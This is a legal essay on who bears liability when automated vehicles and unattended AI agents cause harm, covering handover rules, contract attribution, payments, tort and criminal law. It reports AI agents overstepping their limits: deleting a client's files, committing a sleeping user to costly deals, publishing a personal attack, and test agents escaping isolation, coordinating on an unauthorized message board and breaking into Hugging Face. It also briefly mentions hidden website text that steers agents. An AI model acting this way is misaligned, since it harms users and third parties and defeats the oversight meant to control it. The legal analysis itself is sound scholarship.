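Widen and Koopman's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2024) adds a rule for handovers, under which a statute would specify a part of the takeover period when the human cannot be at fault as a matter of law. A jury could not then reduce an injured user's compensation because the user reacted slowly during that time. People who have been told they may read while the car drives need time to work out what is happening around them. Their 2023 Jurist article, *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, uses the UN regulation's ten seconds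 as an example of such a grace period and notes that no American state had adopted it. Widen and Koopman question whether ten seconds would always be enough, and a car might also hand over when a crash is already unavoidable.

Koopman is particularly worried about people becoming a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car absorbs an impact. For cars that a human must supervise throughout, his rules require effective monitoring of the driver and oblige the driver to step in only when a reasonable person would know to.

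A fixed period is imperfect because people recover their attention at different speeds. Ten seconds may be too short for someone absorbed in a film, and would excuse someone who looked up after three seconds, saw a pedestrian and did nothing. But the rule only sets a minimum. After the ten seconds, a court can still ask whether the person acted reasonably, whereas the British user becomes answerable for the car's driving as soon as the transition period ends. A minimum seems better than leaving every jury to decide, after a death, how quickly someone who was reading should have looked up.

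The standard of an attentive human may also be too low for a machine that never gets tired. Britain's government has proposed a similar standard, the "careful and competent" driver, for authorising cars. Some respondents told the Department for Transport that this was unambitious given what the technology can do, while companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured. Under a negligence rule, a company would escape liability for a crash that a careful human would also have had, even if better software could have avoided it. Product liability might cover that case, which is a good reason to keep both kinds of liability.

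In Britain, a 2018 act requires the insurer of a car that is driving itself to pay the people it injures, without proof of fault, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. Victims get paid sooner, but the insurer and the manufacturer may still have to argue over who was at fault.

### Two drivers who failed to watch

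Rafaela Vasquez and Kevin Aziz Riad had no such protection, because they had to watch the road continuously. Vasquez was the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Riad was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, when his car ran a red light near Los Angeles in December 2019 and killed two people in another car.

Arizona charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. California charged Riad with vehicular manslaughter, which Widen and Koopman describe as negligent homicide. He pleaded no contest and also received probation. Neither Uber nor Tesla faced criminal charges. An Arizona prosecutor concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's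 family, and the families of the people killed in California sued both Riad and Tesla.

Uber described its car's system as Level 4, which in a finished product would need no human help, but assigned a safety driver because the car was still being tested. Tesla's system was Level 2, and its manual required the driver to pay constant attention. Despite this difference, prosecutors in both states argued that the human had ultimate responsibility. Widen and Koopman object in Jurist that this ignored automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, although complacency may have helped keep both defendants out of jail.

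The objection works better as a criticism of the companies' arrangements than as a defence of the drivers. Vasquez was paid to watch and Riad had been told to, and a pedestrian can't be expected to bear the risk that they would get bored. But Uber and Tesla had designed tasks that depended on people staying alert with almost nothing to do, and only the drivers were prosecuted.

The British immunity wouldn't have helped either of them. It applies only to features that the government has authorised as self-driving, and in any other car the human remains the driver. A manufacturer can't grant the immunity by telling customers they needn't pay attention. From January 2027, UK law will also prohibit marketing an unauthorised car to end users as "self-driving" or "driverless".

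American drivers have less certainty. When Mercedes-Benz was preparing to sell a Level 3 car in Nevada and California, Widen and Koopman warned that a court could still hold the user criminally liable for the car's mistakes. This could happen even if the company said that the user could read a book, because a company's manual doesn't determine what counts as a crime.

### Duties that an inattentive person can perform

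The duty that Vasquez and Riad failed to perform lasted as long as the car was moving, and they had no warning of when it would matter. Parliament removed that duty for the user-in-charge. Most of the duties it kept are separate tasks that a person can know about in advance and finish quickly, such as checking a load or paying a toll. A transition demand comes with little notice, but the user knows beforehand that one may come and how to respond, and the car must make it hard to miss.

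Some of the remaining duties fit this description badly. Staying awake is a continuous task, and the Law Commissions expected users to monitor their own drowsiness even if the car did too. Children can take off their seat belts at any time. But users can perform these duties without watching the traffic, because they concern the person and the inside of the car. Taking over at speed is also much harder than noticing the alarm, and a law that sets too short a countdown could recreate the problem it was meant to solve.

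The user in the overnight case would have failed as a user-in-charge by going to bed. Comparable duties for an AI agent's user might be to set a spending limit before going to sleep and to answer the agent's questions in the morning. The agent in the overnight case never asked any questions, so the user had none to ignore.

By the reasoning of section 49(2), the user would be responsible for giving a vague instruction and broad permissions, not for the deletion itself. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't settle whether the hotel has a valid booking.

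## Is a user bound by a deal the agent made unseen?

In the overnight case, the agent booked a hotel room at a price the user never saw. If a human assistant had made the booking, a court would ask whether the assistant had authority to spend that much. An AI agent can't have authority in this sense, because the common law doesn't recognise software as an agent. The booking probably binds the user anyway, and may be harder to get out of than one made by an assistant.

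### Why software is a tool in law

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it; the program cannot be a principal or an agent (section 1.04, comment e). On this view, the user booked the room and used software to do it.

A human agent's deals do not always bind the employer, a limit that does not apply to tools. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over rivals that charge $100 and $75. The employer probably has to accept this, because an assistant who knew only that the job was urgent could reasonably believe the employer would agree to the price. If the assistant had chartered a jet, that would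 probably have gone too far, and the employer could refuse to pay unless the employer had led the charter company to believe the assistant could make the deal.

The law doesn't consider what a tool reasonably believed, so that limit doesn't protect a user whose agent is treated as a tool. Desai and Riedl use agency law to identify harms for engineers to prevent, and don't want courts to apply it directly to software. Engineers would prevent these harms partly through the interfaces that control what one program may request from another. Such safeguards might prevent another expensive booking, but they don't help a user whose agent has already made one.

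### Contracts that nobody read

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act calls software that acts without a person's attention an "electronic agent", although its drafters regarded such software as a tool. In the wording of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two of these programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form one, so it makes no difference whether the hotel used a booking system or a night clerk. The drafters explained that the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine.

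Section 14 answers the objection that no human intended the deal, and section 9 covers whose deal it is. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comment includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. The drafters' example is a computer that sends purchase orders, within set limits, when stock runs low. The hotel can prove the connection by any means, such as showing that the booking came through the user's login.

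The computer that reorders stock follows much narrower instructions than an agent told to find "a good hotel". The drafters assumed that electronic agents would keep to their preset programming, but they foresaw software that learns from experience and left courts to adapt the definition if such software arrived. The user could argue that a rule for reordering stock shouldn't cover software that picks hotels by its own standards, but the argument is weaker because the user chose the software for that ability.

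Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which also applies in New York, a contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent took part, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie considers the Act's definition of an electronic agent broad enough to cover modern AI agents, but notes that this condition leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. The condition would matter most if somebody had hijacked the agent, but here the overnight user gave the instruction.

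The user also works for the consultancy, and an employee, unlike software, can be an agent in the full legal sense. If the user made the booking in the firm's name, the software's act counts as the user's own. Whether the user could commit the firm to that price then depends on ordinary agency law. A travel policy with a price cap would limit the user's actual authority, but the hotel has never seen the policy and might still rely on apparent authority.

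### Help for people who mistype

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets some people escape a mistaken deal. Suppose a traveller books directly on a hotel's website and types 11 nights instead of one. Under section 10(2), the traveller can avoid the effect of the error if the website gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The traveller must also tell the hotel promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from the booking. The hotel can protect itself by adding a confirmation screen, which the drafters wanted to encourage, but it can't remove the traveller's right in its terms and conditions.

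This rule does not help the overnight user, because it covers only an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Here the user was asleep, and their own agent made the mistake. The official comment classifies this as a system error and leaves it to other rules. Section 10(1) protects a party who followed an agreed security procedure if the error got through because the other party did not follow it, but guests and hotels seldom agree on one. That leaves the ordinary law of mistake, which in the United States can release someone from a deal when the other side had reason to know of the mistake.

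The booking probably did not even contain the kind of error section 10 covers. The drafters' examples are a computer that changes an order for 100 widgets to 1,000 and a buyer who types 1,000 by accident. The agent's booking reached the hotel exactly as the agent sent it. A confirmation screen might not have helped either, because the agent could have clicked through it.

It makes some sense to treat the two kinds of mistake differently, because a hotel can redesign its own website but can't repair its guests' software. But many users can't repair that software either, because they subscribe to an agent that a developer built and can change at any time. Section 10 gives the developer no role.

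### The United Nations rule on unexpected actions

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). A model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. Earlier UN texts were based on the assumption that the parties ran their own systems or had someone run them on their behalf. UNCITRAL's guide to the new law also discusses people who use a third party's system and have little control over how it works.

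Article 5 protects contracts that no human reviewed, much as section 14 does in the United States. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if that person didn't know about each step. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution. The user can still bring any claim that other law allows against the company that supplied the system.

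Article 8 softens this. Under it, the hotel couldn't rely on the booking if two things were true:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the agent to make it; and
- the hotel knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Under the guide, an action is unexpected if it would have led the party to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. The drafters thought a separate rule was unnecessary and might harm existing contract law, so they made article 8 optional.

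The overnight user would struggle to meet these conditions. Someone who asks for a good hotel and sets no price limit should expect that it may be expensive, although perhaps not three times the usual price. A bigger obstacle is that the hotel doesn't know what this guest normally pays. The parties can also agree to exclude article 8, so a hotel might try to use its terms to make every agent's booking final, subject to consumer law.

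### Ten bitcoin for one ether

A party's knowledge is harder to determine when both sides let software make the deal. The best-known decision on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), about trades on a cryptocurrency exchange.

Quoine ran the exchange and also made most of the standing offers on it, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update this program, so the program lost access to outside prices. The number of offers on the exchange fell. Six days later the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it, and automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available.

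That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had written almost all of its trading software. He had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for the software to use if the exchange ran out of other offers. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for roughly 3,093 bitcoin, when it was worth about 12. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

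Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of the customers' mistake. It had to show that B2C2 knew or should have known about the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 had known that the trades were happening, so four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The majority would also have counted anything he learned before the trades took place, so a trader can't discover someone else's error and leave a program running to profit from it.

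The majority also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but both sides' programs had run as written. The parties had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a chance to review the terms before each trade, and the judges saw no principled reason to add one afterwards. B2C2 won on breach of contract but lost a separate claim for breach of trust.

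Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that whether the overnight trades were binding should depend on what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts. Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or any outsider. He didn't think Quoine's carelessness was decisive, and pointed out that the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

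The majority's approach suits AI agents badly. It depends on software always giving the same output for the same input, so that a court can work back from the result to what the programmer had in mind. Nobody who built or instructed the overnight agent had this hotel in mind. If the hotel also used AI to set its prices, there might be nobody on either side who foresaw the deal, and the party whose software got the better terms would keep the gain. Mance's test fits better because it doesn't require a programmer to have foreseen anything, though it makes the outcome less certain.

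Even Mance's test wouldn't release the overnight user from the deal, because a hotelier who read the booking in the morning would see an ordinary guest in an expensive room. The result might be different if a fault had raised the price of a $450 room to $45,000.

### If the hotel knew that something was wrong

Apparent authority also depends on what the other side had reason to believe. Strictly, it applies only to agents who are persons, but a court might apply it to software by analogy. Baker McKenzie expects it to raise practical questions about what permissions and credentials someone gave an agent, and how they presented its authority to outsiders. The overnight user let the agent submit bookings and pay for them. A hotel that receives a plausible name and a working card has good reason to think the cardholder wants the room, and may not know that software made the booking.

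Small changes to the facts would weaken the hotel's position:

- If the booking had carried a spending limit that the hotel's system could read, the hotel couldn't reasonably have believed that the agent had authority to exceed it.
- If the agent had booked 40 rooms for one traveller, a careful hotel should have asked why.
- If the hotel had hidden text on its website to steer AI agents towards its dearest room, it would have caused the mistake itself. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that bad actors may induce unauthorised purchases in this way, and that it may be difficult to separate such interference from legitimate persuasion.

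A user shouldn't be able to challenge a booking just because the hotel knew it was dealing with an AI agent and that such agents sometimes choose badly. Otherwise users could challenge almost any booking an agent made, and hotels might stop accepting bookings from agents.

If a human agent had made the booking, the hotel might be able to pursue that agent. An agent who conceals the principal becomes a party to the contract, and one who falsely claims authority may have to compensate the hotel. Software can't pay, so if the user isn't bound by the deal, the hotel bears the loss unless it can recover from the developer. That is a reason to hold the user to the booking in doubtful cases, since the user chose the agent and could have set a limit.

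### Does giving an agent a card authorise what it buys?

Even if a bank refunds the hotel's charge, the hotel could still sue for the price, because a valid payment and a binding contract are separate matters. People who regret a small purchase are more likely to call their bank than a lawyer. Desai and Riedl cite a Washington Post columnist who reported that OpenAI's agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Mondaq's *When AI Clicks Pay* predicts more disputes in which the user calls a charge unauthorised while the bank and the merchant see a valid order.

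American rules typically cap a consumer's losses from unauthorised payments at $50 on credit cards and up to $500 on debit cards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). These caps may offer little protection when the user's own agent made the payment. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that, for debit cards and bank transfers, the law presumes that a consumer who gave an agent the credentials authorised its payments, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, warned in January 2026 that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes.

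The federal rule, Regulation E, doesn't count a transfer as unauthorised if it was made by a "person" to whom the consumer gave the card or login. This exception applies until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. A user could argue that it doesn't cover an agent, because software isn't a person. The transfer would still be authorised if the agent is the user's tool, because the user would then have made it.

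Credit card charges are easier for the user to dispute. A charge counts as authorized if whoever started the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority, which Goodwin thinks arguably covers an agent that oversteps. But a cardholder may also dispute a purchase that they haven't accepted or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The overnight user has a better chance if they complain in the morning, because once a guest has slept in the room, it will be hard to deny accepting it. These rules mainly protect consumers, so the consultancy's right to dispute a charge to its own account would depend more on its contract with the bank.

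Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A record of the card being used doesn't necessarily prove consent. It is unclear whether telling an agent to "book a good hotel" counts as consent to a charge it chose later. Many online payments also require the customer to approve the amount and the recipient, for example in a banking app, which a sleeping user can't do. A user who had given the agent the means to pass that check would find it harder to deny consent, and the bank might call this gross negligence and refuse a refund.

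A European refund rule could apply to the hotel case. For a payment that goes through the seller, such as a card payment, the payer can claim a refund within eight weeks if the authorisation did not specify an exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their past spending. The overnight user was charged three times the usual price, which could meet the second condition. But the booking page presumably showed an exact amount, and the agent accepted it, so the refund would depend on whether the authorisation was the agent's click or the user's instruction at bedtime.

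European consumers can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. That would let users undo many of an agent's mistakes, but it doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

### What regulators have said so far

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said on 31 March 2026 that it would consider whether payments by AI agents need new or changed regulation, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026). In June, the American congressman Bill Foster asked whether the law was ready for a payment that "goes off the rails" because an agent did something unauthorised, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI Agents Raise New Questions Around Liability and Consumer* (2026).

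Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission's options for dealing with contracts made by AI systems included adopting the UN model law or issuing recommendations and voluntary contract terms. An outside study was due in 2026. In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes terms for businesses, but the institute had not approved them when the draft appeared in May.

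US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill would let registered agents use large online platforms on the same terms as the people who send them, and would require the agents' providers to follow users' instructions and take reasonable care. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it does not address when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the losses when an agent acts without authorisation. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected.

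## Who pays when an unattended agent harms someone else?

In the overnight case, the hotel at least received a booking, but the client agreed to nothing that night and lost its files. The client may have a claim under its contract with the consultancy if the consultancy promised to keep the files safe. Otherwise it must rely on tort, the branch of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause outside any agreement.

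Treating the agent as a tool binds the user to whatever it does in contract law, but tends to protect the user in tort. A person whose hammer breaks and hits a bystander normally owes nothing unless they were careless with it. A court could therefore hold the user to the hotel booking but find that they owe the client nothing.

The client could argue that somebody was careless with the agent, that somebody must answer for the agent as an employer answers for an employee, that the developer supplied a defective product, or that somebody should pay regardless of fault. It can combine these arguments and sue several defendants at once.

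### Blaming the software

None of the defendants is likely to avoid liability by blaming the agent. Air Canada tried a similar defence in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated part of the airline's website as a separate legal entity.

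The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The correct policy was elsewhere on the website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another. A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Both cases were about false information, not software that had acted on somebody's behalf.

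California has put the principle into a statute that also covers actions. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The defendant may still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

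So the user, the consultancy and the developer could not blame the agent in a Californian court, but they could blame each other. The developer might argue that the user had switched off the approval prompts, and the user might argue that the software should have required confirmation before deleting anything. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that the statute does not specify how to divide responsibility among them.

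### Was the user careless?

In a negligence claim, the client would have to prove that the user owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The user could have been careless in choosing the agent, instructing it or supervising it.

The consultancy chose this agent and connected it to the shared drive. If the product was known for deleting files, or if the consultancy kept no backups, the client has a better complaint against the consultancy than against the user. The client's best argument against the user is that the user asked the agent to tidy files that included the client's, left it free to delete things, and didn't tell it to leave the client's folder alone.

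The complaint about supervision is weaker than it sounds, because failing to watch matters only if a reasonable person would have watched and watching would have prevented the loss. An agent can delete a folder in a second or two, so even a user watching the screen might have been too late to stop it.

Going to sleep counts against the user in a different way, because someone who knows they will be unavailable until morning has more reason to take precautions beforehand. Similarly, a driver can leave a car parked on a hill but is careless to leave the handbrake off. The client would do better to focus on what the user did at 11 p.m., before going to sleep, than on what the user missed while asleep at 3 a.m.

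The user might reply that the deletion was unforeseeable. Yao thinks unforeseeability is a serious problem for negligence law, because users can't predict which steps an agent will take and developers can't predict which mistake it will make. Some scholars answer that courts can ask about foreseeability more generally. It is easy to foresee that an agent with permission to delete will sometimes delete the wrong thing, even if nobody could have said which folder. Yao accepts that this may be enough to create a duty of care, but not that it helps a court divide the blame.

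The type of loss could also be an obstacle to a negligence claim. American and British courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm in such claims, and they may put lost business data in that category. A contract claim would avoid this difficulty.

If the user was careless, the consultancy will probably pay, because the user is its employee and was doing its work, so vicarious liability applies. The client's claim is about the employee's carelessness, so it doesn't need a legal theory about AI. A freelancer who gave the same agent the same instruction would have to pay personally.

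### If the agent were an employee

Suppose instead that the user was careful and told the agent never to touch client files, but the agent deleted them anyway. If a human assistant had ignored that instruction while tidying up, the consultancy would normally have to pay, even though neither it nor the user was at fault. The client would like the same rule to apply to software.

One difficulty is that an employer pays only when the employee has committed a wrong, and software can't commit one because it has no legal duties. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the people who design, deploy and use AI systems shouldn't benefit from the systems' lack of intentions. They propose that courts judge a system's conduct by objective standards, such as whether a reasonable person would have done the same, and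 hold those people responsible. Widen and Koopman's "computer driver", which a court would compare with a careful human driver, applies much the same idea to cars.

Under this approach, the client would have to prove that a careful human assistant wouldn't have deleted the files. That seems easy here, since most assistants would ask before destroying a client's work. It also wouldn't matter that the user was asleep, because employers are liable for what their staff do unsupervised.

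It is less clear that an agent resembles an employee. People who hire an independent contractor, such as a builder, are usually not liable for the contractor's negligence. Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor depends on who controls how the work gets done. Yao argues that a user who sets a goal and lets the agent work out the steps is more like someone who hires a contractor, so responsibility for bad methods should usually fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent so much freedom.

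This would give users a reason to supervise less, because the less a user controlled the agent, the more it would resemble a contractor and the less the user would owe. Under American agency law, it also matters whether the employer had the *right* to control the work, even if the employer never used it. A user who can change an agent's permissions or stop it at any time keeps that right while asleep. The rule for contractors is tolerable mainly because an injured person can sue the contractor, but an agent has no money, so Yao has to find another defendant.

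Employers are also not liable when an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own, which lawyers call a "frolic". Yao would apply this to an agent that adopts a goal nobody gave it. The user would then owe nothing and the developer would be strictly liable. The overnight agent was not on a frolic, because deleting files was a bad attempt at the tidying it had been asked to do.

In the best-known American case on AI and agency, the agent was a company, Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleged that Workday had discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability in more than 100 applications. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let most of his claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates, which employers traditionally do themselves.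 In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

The defendant in *Mobley v Workday* can pay, and the case shows that a company can acquire legal duties by using software to do a customer's job. But the theory depends on discrimination statutes that extend to an employer's agents, and no equivalent statute covers a developer whose AI agent deletes files.

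### A product that deletes files

A product liability claim would focus on the developer rather than the user. The client would have to show that the agent was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the loss. For a design defect, many American states require the claimant to identify a reasonable, safer alternative. The client could argue that the agent should have asked for confirmation, or moved the files to a recycle bin from which the consultancy could restore them.

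Yao would require developers to build in such a check whenever an action is irreversible, affects outsiders, involves significant money or has legal consequences. Some coding agents already ask for approval before they run certain commands. Yao objects that these prompts respond to technical risks and may not appear when the agent is about to commit its user to a payment or publish a claim about someone.

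The user's absence helps the client, because a developer that advertises an agent as able to work alone can hardly argue that the user should have been watching it. The developer's better defence is that the user chose a setting that removed the prompts. Yao would let an informed and specific choice of this kind increase the user's share of the blame, but would not treat it as permission for everything that followed. The client never agreed to the setting, so the user's choice should not defeat its claim.

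American courts have often hesitated to call software a product. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies over a chatbot that a mother blamed for her son's death. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary, but it favours the client, whose complaint is entirely about design.

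The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise later through updates they control.

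The client still couldn't use the directive, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. If the agent had wiped a family's photographs, the family might have a good claim against the developer, but a business that loses its records must rely on other law.

### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, the client would have to prove only that the agent caused the loss and that the defendant belongs to the group the law holds responsible. The common law applies strict liability only to a few unusual dangers, such as explosives and wild animals. A court is unlikely to add software that tidies folders, so a legislature would have to do it.

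Some scholars think strict liability should apply. David Vladeck argued in 2014 that advanced AI fits so badly with the usual rules about principals and agents that strict liability might be the only stable solution. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress in September 2026 to adopt it for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

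This rule would be the simplest for the client, which wouldn't have to reconstruct what the user typed, what the agent did or whether anyone could have stopped it. Whether the user was asleep would matter only in a later argument between the developer and the user about sharing the cost. A developer can also spread that cost over all its subscribers, or buy insurance. HSB, an insurer owned by Munich Re, announced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026.

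The drawback of strict liability for developers is that they would pay for some losses that the user was better placed to prevent. A user who deliberately turns off every safeguard and lets an agent work on the only copy of a client's files should not be able to make the developer pay for all the damage. Strict liability is easier to defend when the agent does something irreversible that the user had forbidden or had no reason to expect.

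### Dividing the loss

Yao objects to the assumption that one party must be responsible for everything an agent does. Tort law already has ways to split a loss, such as comparative fault, under which each party pays according to its share of the blame. Courts lack a method for deciding the shares when a human set the goal and software chose the steps. Yao proposes that they look at the particular step that caused the harm and ask four questions, which the agent's activity log should answer:

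- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals and actions connect it to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation?

For the deletion, the answers to the first, second and fourth questions are yes, and the answer to the third depends on the settings. Yao would therefore treat the deletion as a bad way of pursuing the user's goal and blame the developer or deployer for the missing check. If the user had knowingly given the agent unlimited permission to delete, the user would share the blame.

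Yao tests the method on a real case that closely resembles the invented one. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a sponsorship deal that would cost Heyneman 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

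Yao thinks that a general request for access to Davos shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment, and that the companies behind the agent may be liable if they built it without spending caps or a confirmation step. Contract law might still have held Heyneman to the deal, as it probably holds the overnight user to the hotel booking. Heyneman could owe the organisers the money and still have a claim against the developer for some of it, though the developer may try to exclude such claims in its terms of service.

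In another of Yao's cases, from February 2026, a volunteer who maintains a piece of software rejected a contribution from an AI agent, which then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The person running the agent had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, and had not read the post before it appeared. Yao would ask how much freedom that person had knowingly granted and whether they had ignored warning signs. The agent's developer could be mainly liable if the software let the agent publish without review. But people can run some of these agents on their own computers using freely available software, so the victim may not find a company to sue that could pay damages.

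The method is more useful for dividing blame than for getting the client paid quickly. It requires a good log, which the developer or deployer usually controls, and a court willing to go through it step by step. Yao would let courts hold gaps in the log against whoever controlled it. Yao concedes that nobody has tested the framework against actual judgments, and that users may habitually approve every request without reading it.

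### A break-in that nobody chose

Prosecutors can bring criminal charges even if the victim won't sue, but most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped an environment it believed was isolated and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, and no human there had told the agents to attack anyone.

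Ohm told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports of the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. American companies can be guilty of crimes their employees commit in the course of their work, but an AI agent isn't an employee.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies to people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. Justice Department guidance says prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the current statute.

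Some people have compared these incidents with the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that disabled much of the early internet. Its author, Robert Morris, was convicted under the same law. He had meant the program to enter other people's computers, though not to cause the damage it did. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says charges against today's AI companies are unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in, and adds that the worm did more real damage.

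Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something a human could be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, disagrees, arguing that only the first company whose agents broke into another's systems could say it didn't know this might happen. After several such incidents, Kajunju argues, a company that lets it happen again is acting knowingly.

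Kajunju's argument is persuasive about the risk, but it doesn't fully show that the statute applies. A company can know that its agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that one of them is breaking into a particular system tonight. That sounds more like recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. Ohm would rely less on criminal law. He thinks state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices could be used to hold companies accountable.

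A recent ruling makes the user's position more awkward. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an assistant that shops for customers, and a lower court barred the assistant from Amazon's website. On 4 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states lifted that order. It held that when a customer sends the assistant to Amazon, "the user" is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court left its ruling in place in September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

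The judges were deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win. They also relied on the fact that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). An agent that spends the night visiting websites its user never mentioned would be a harder case.

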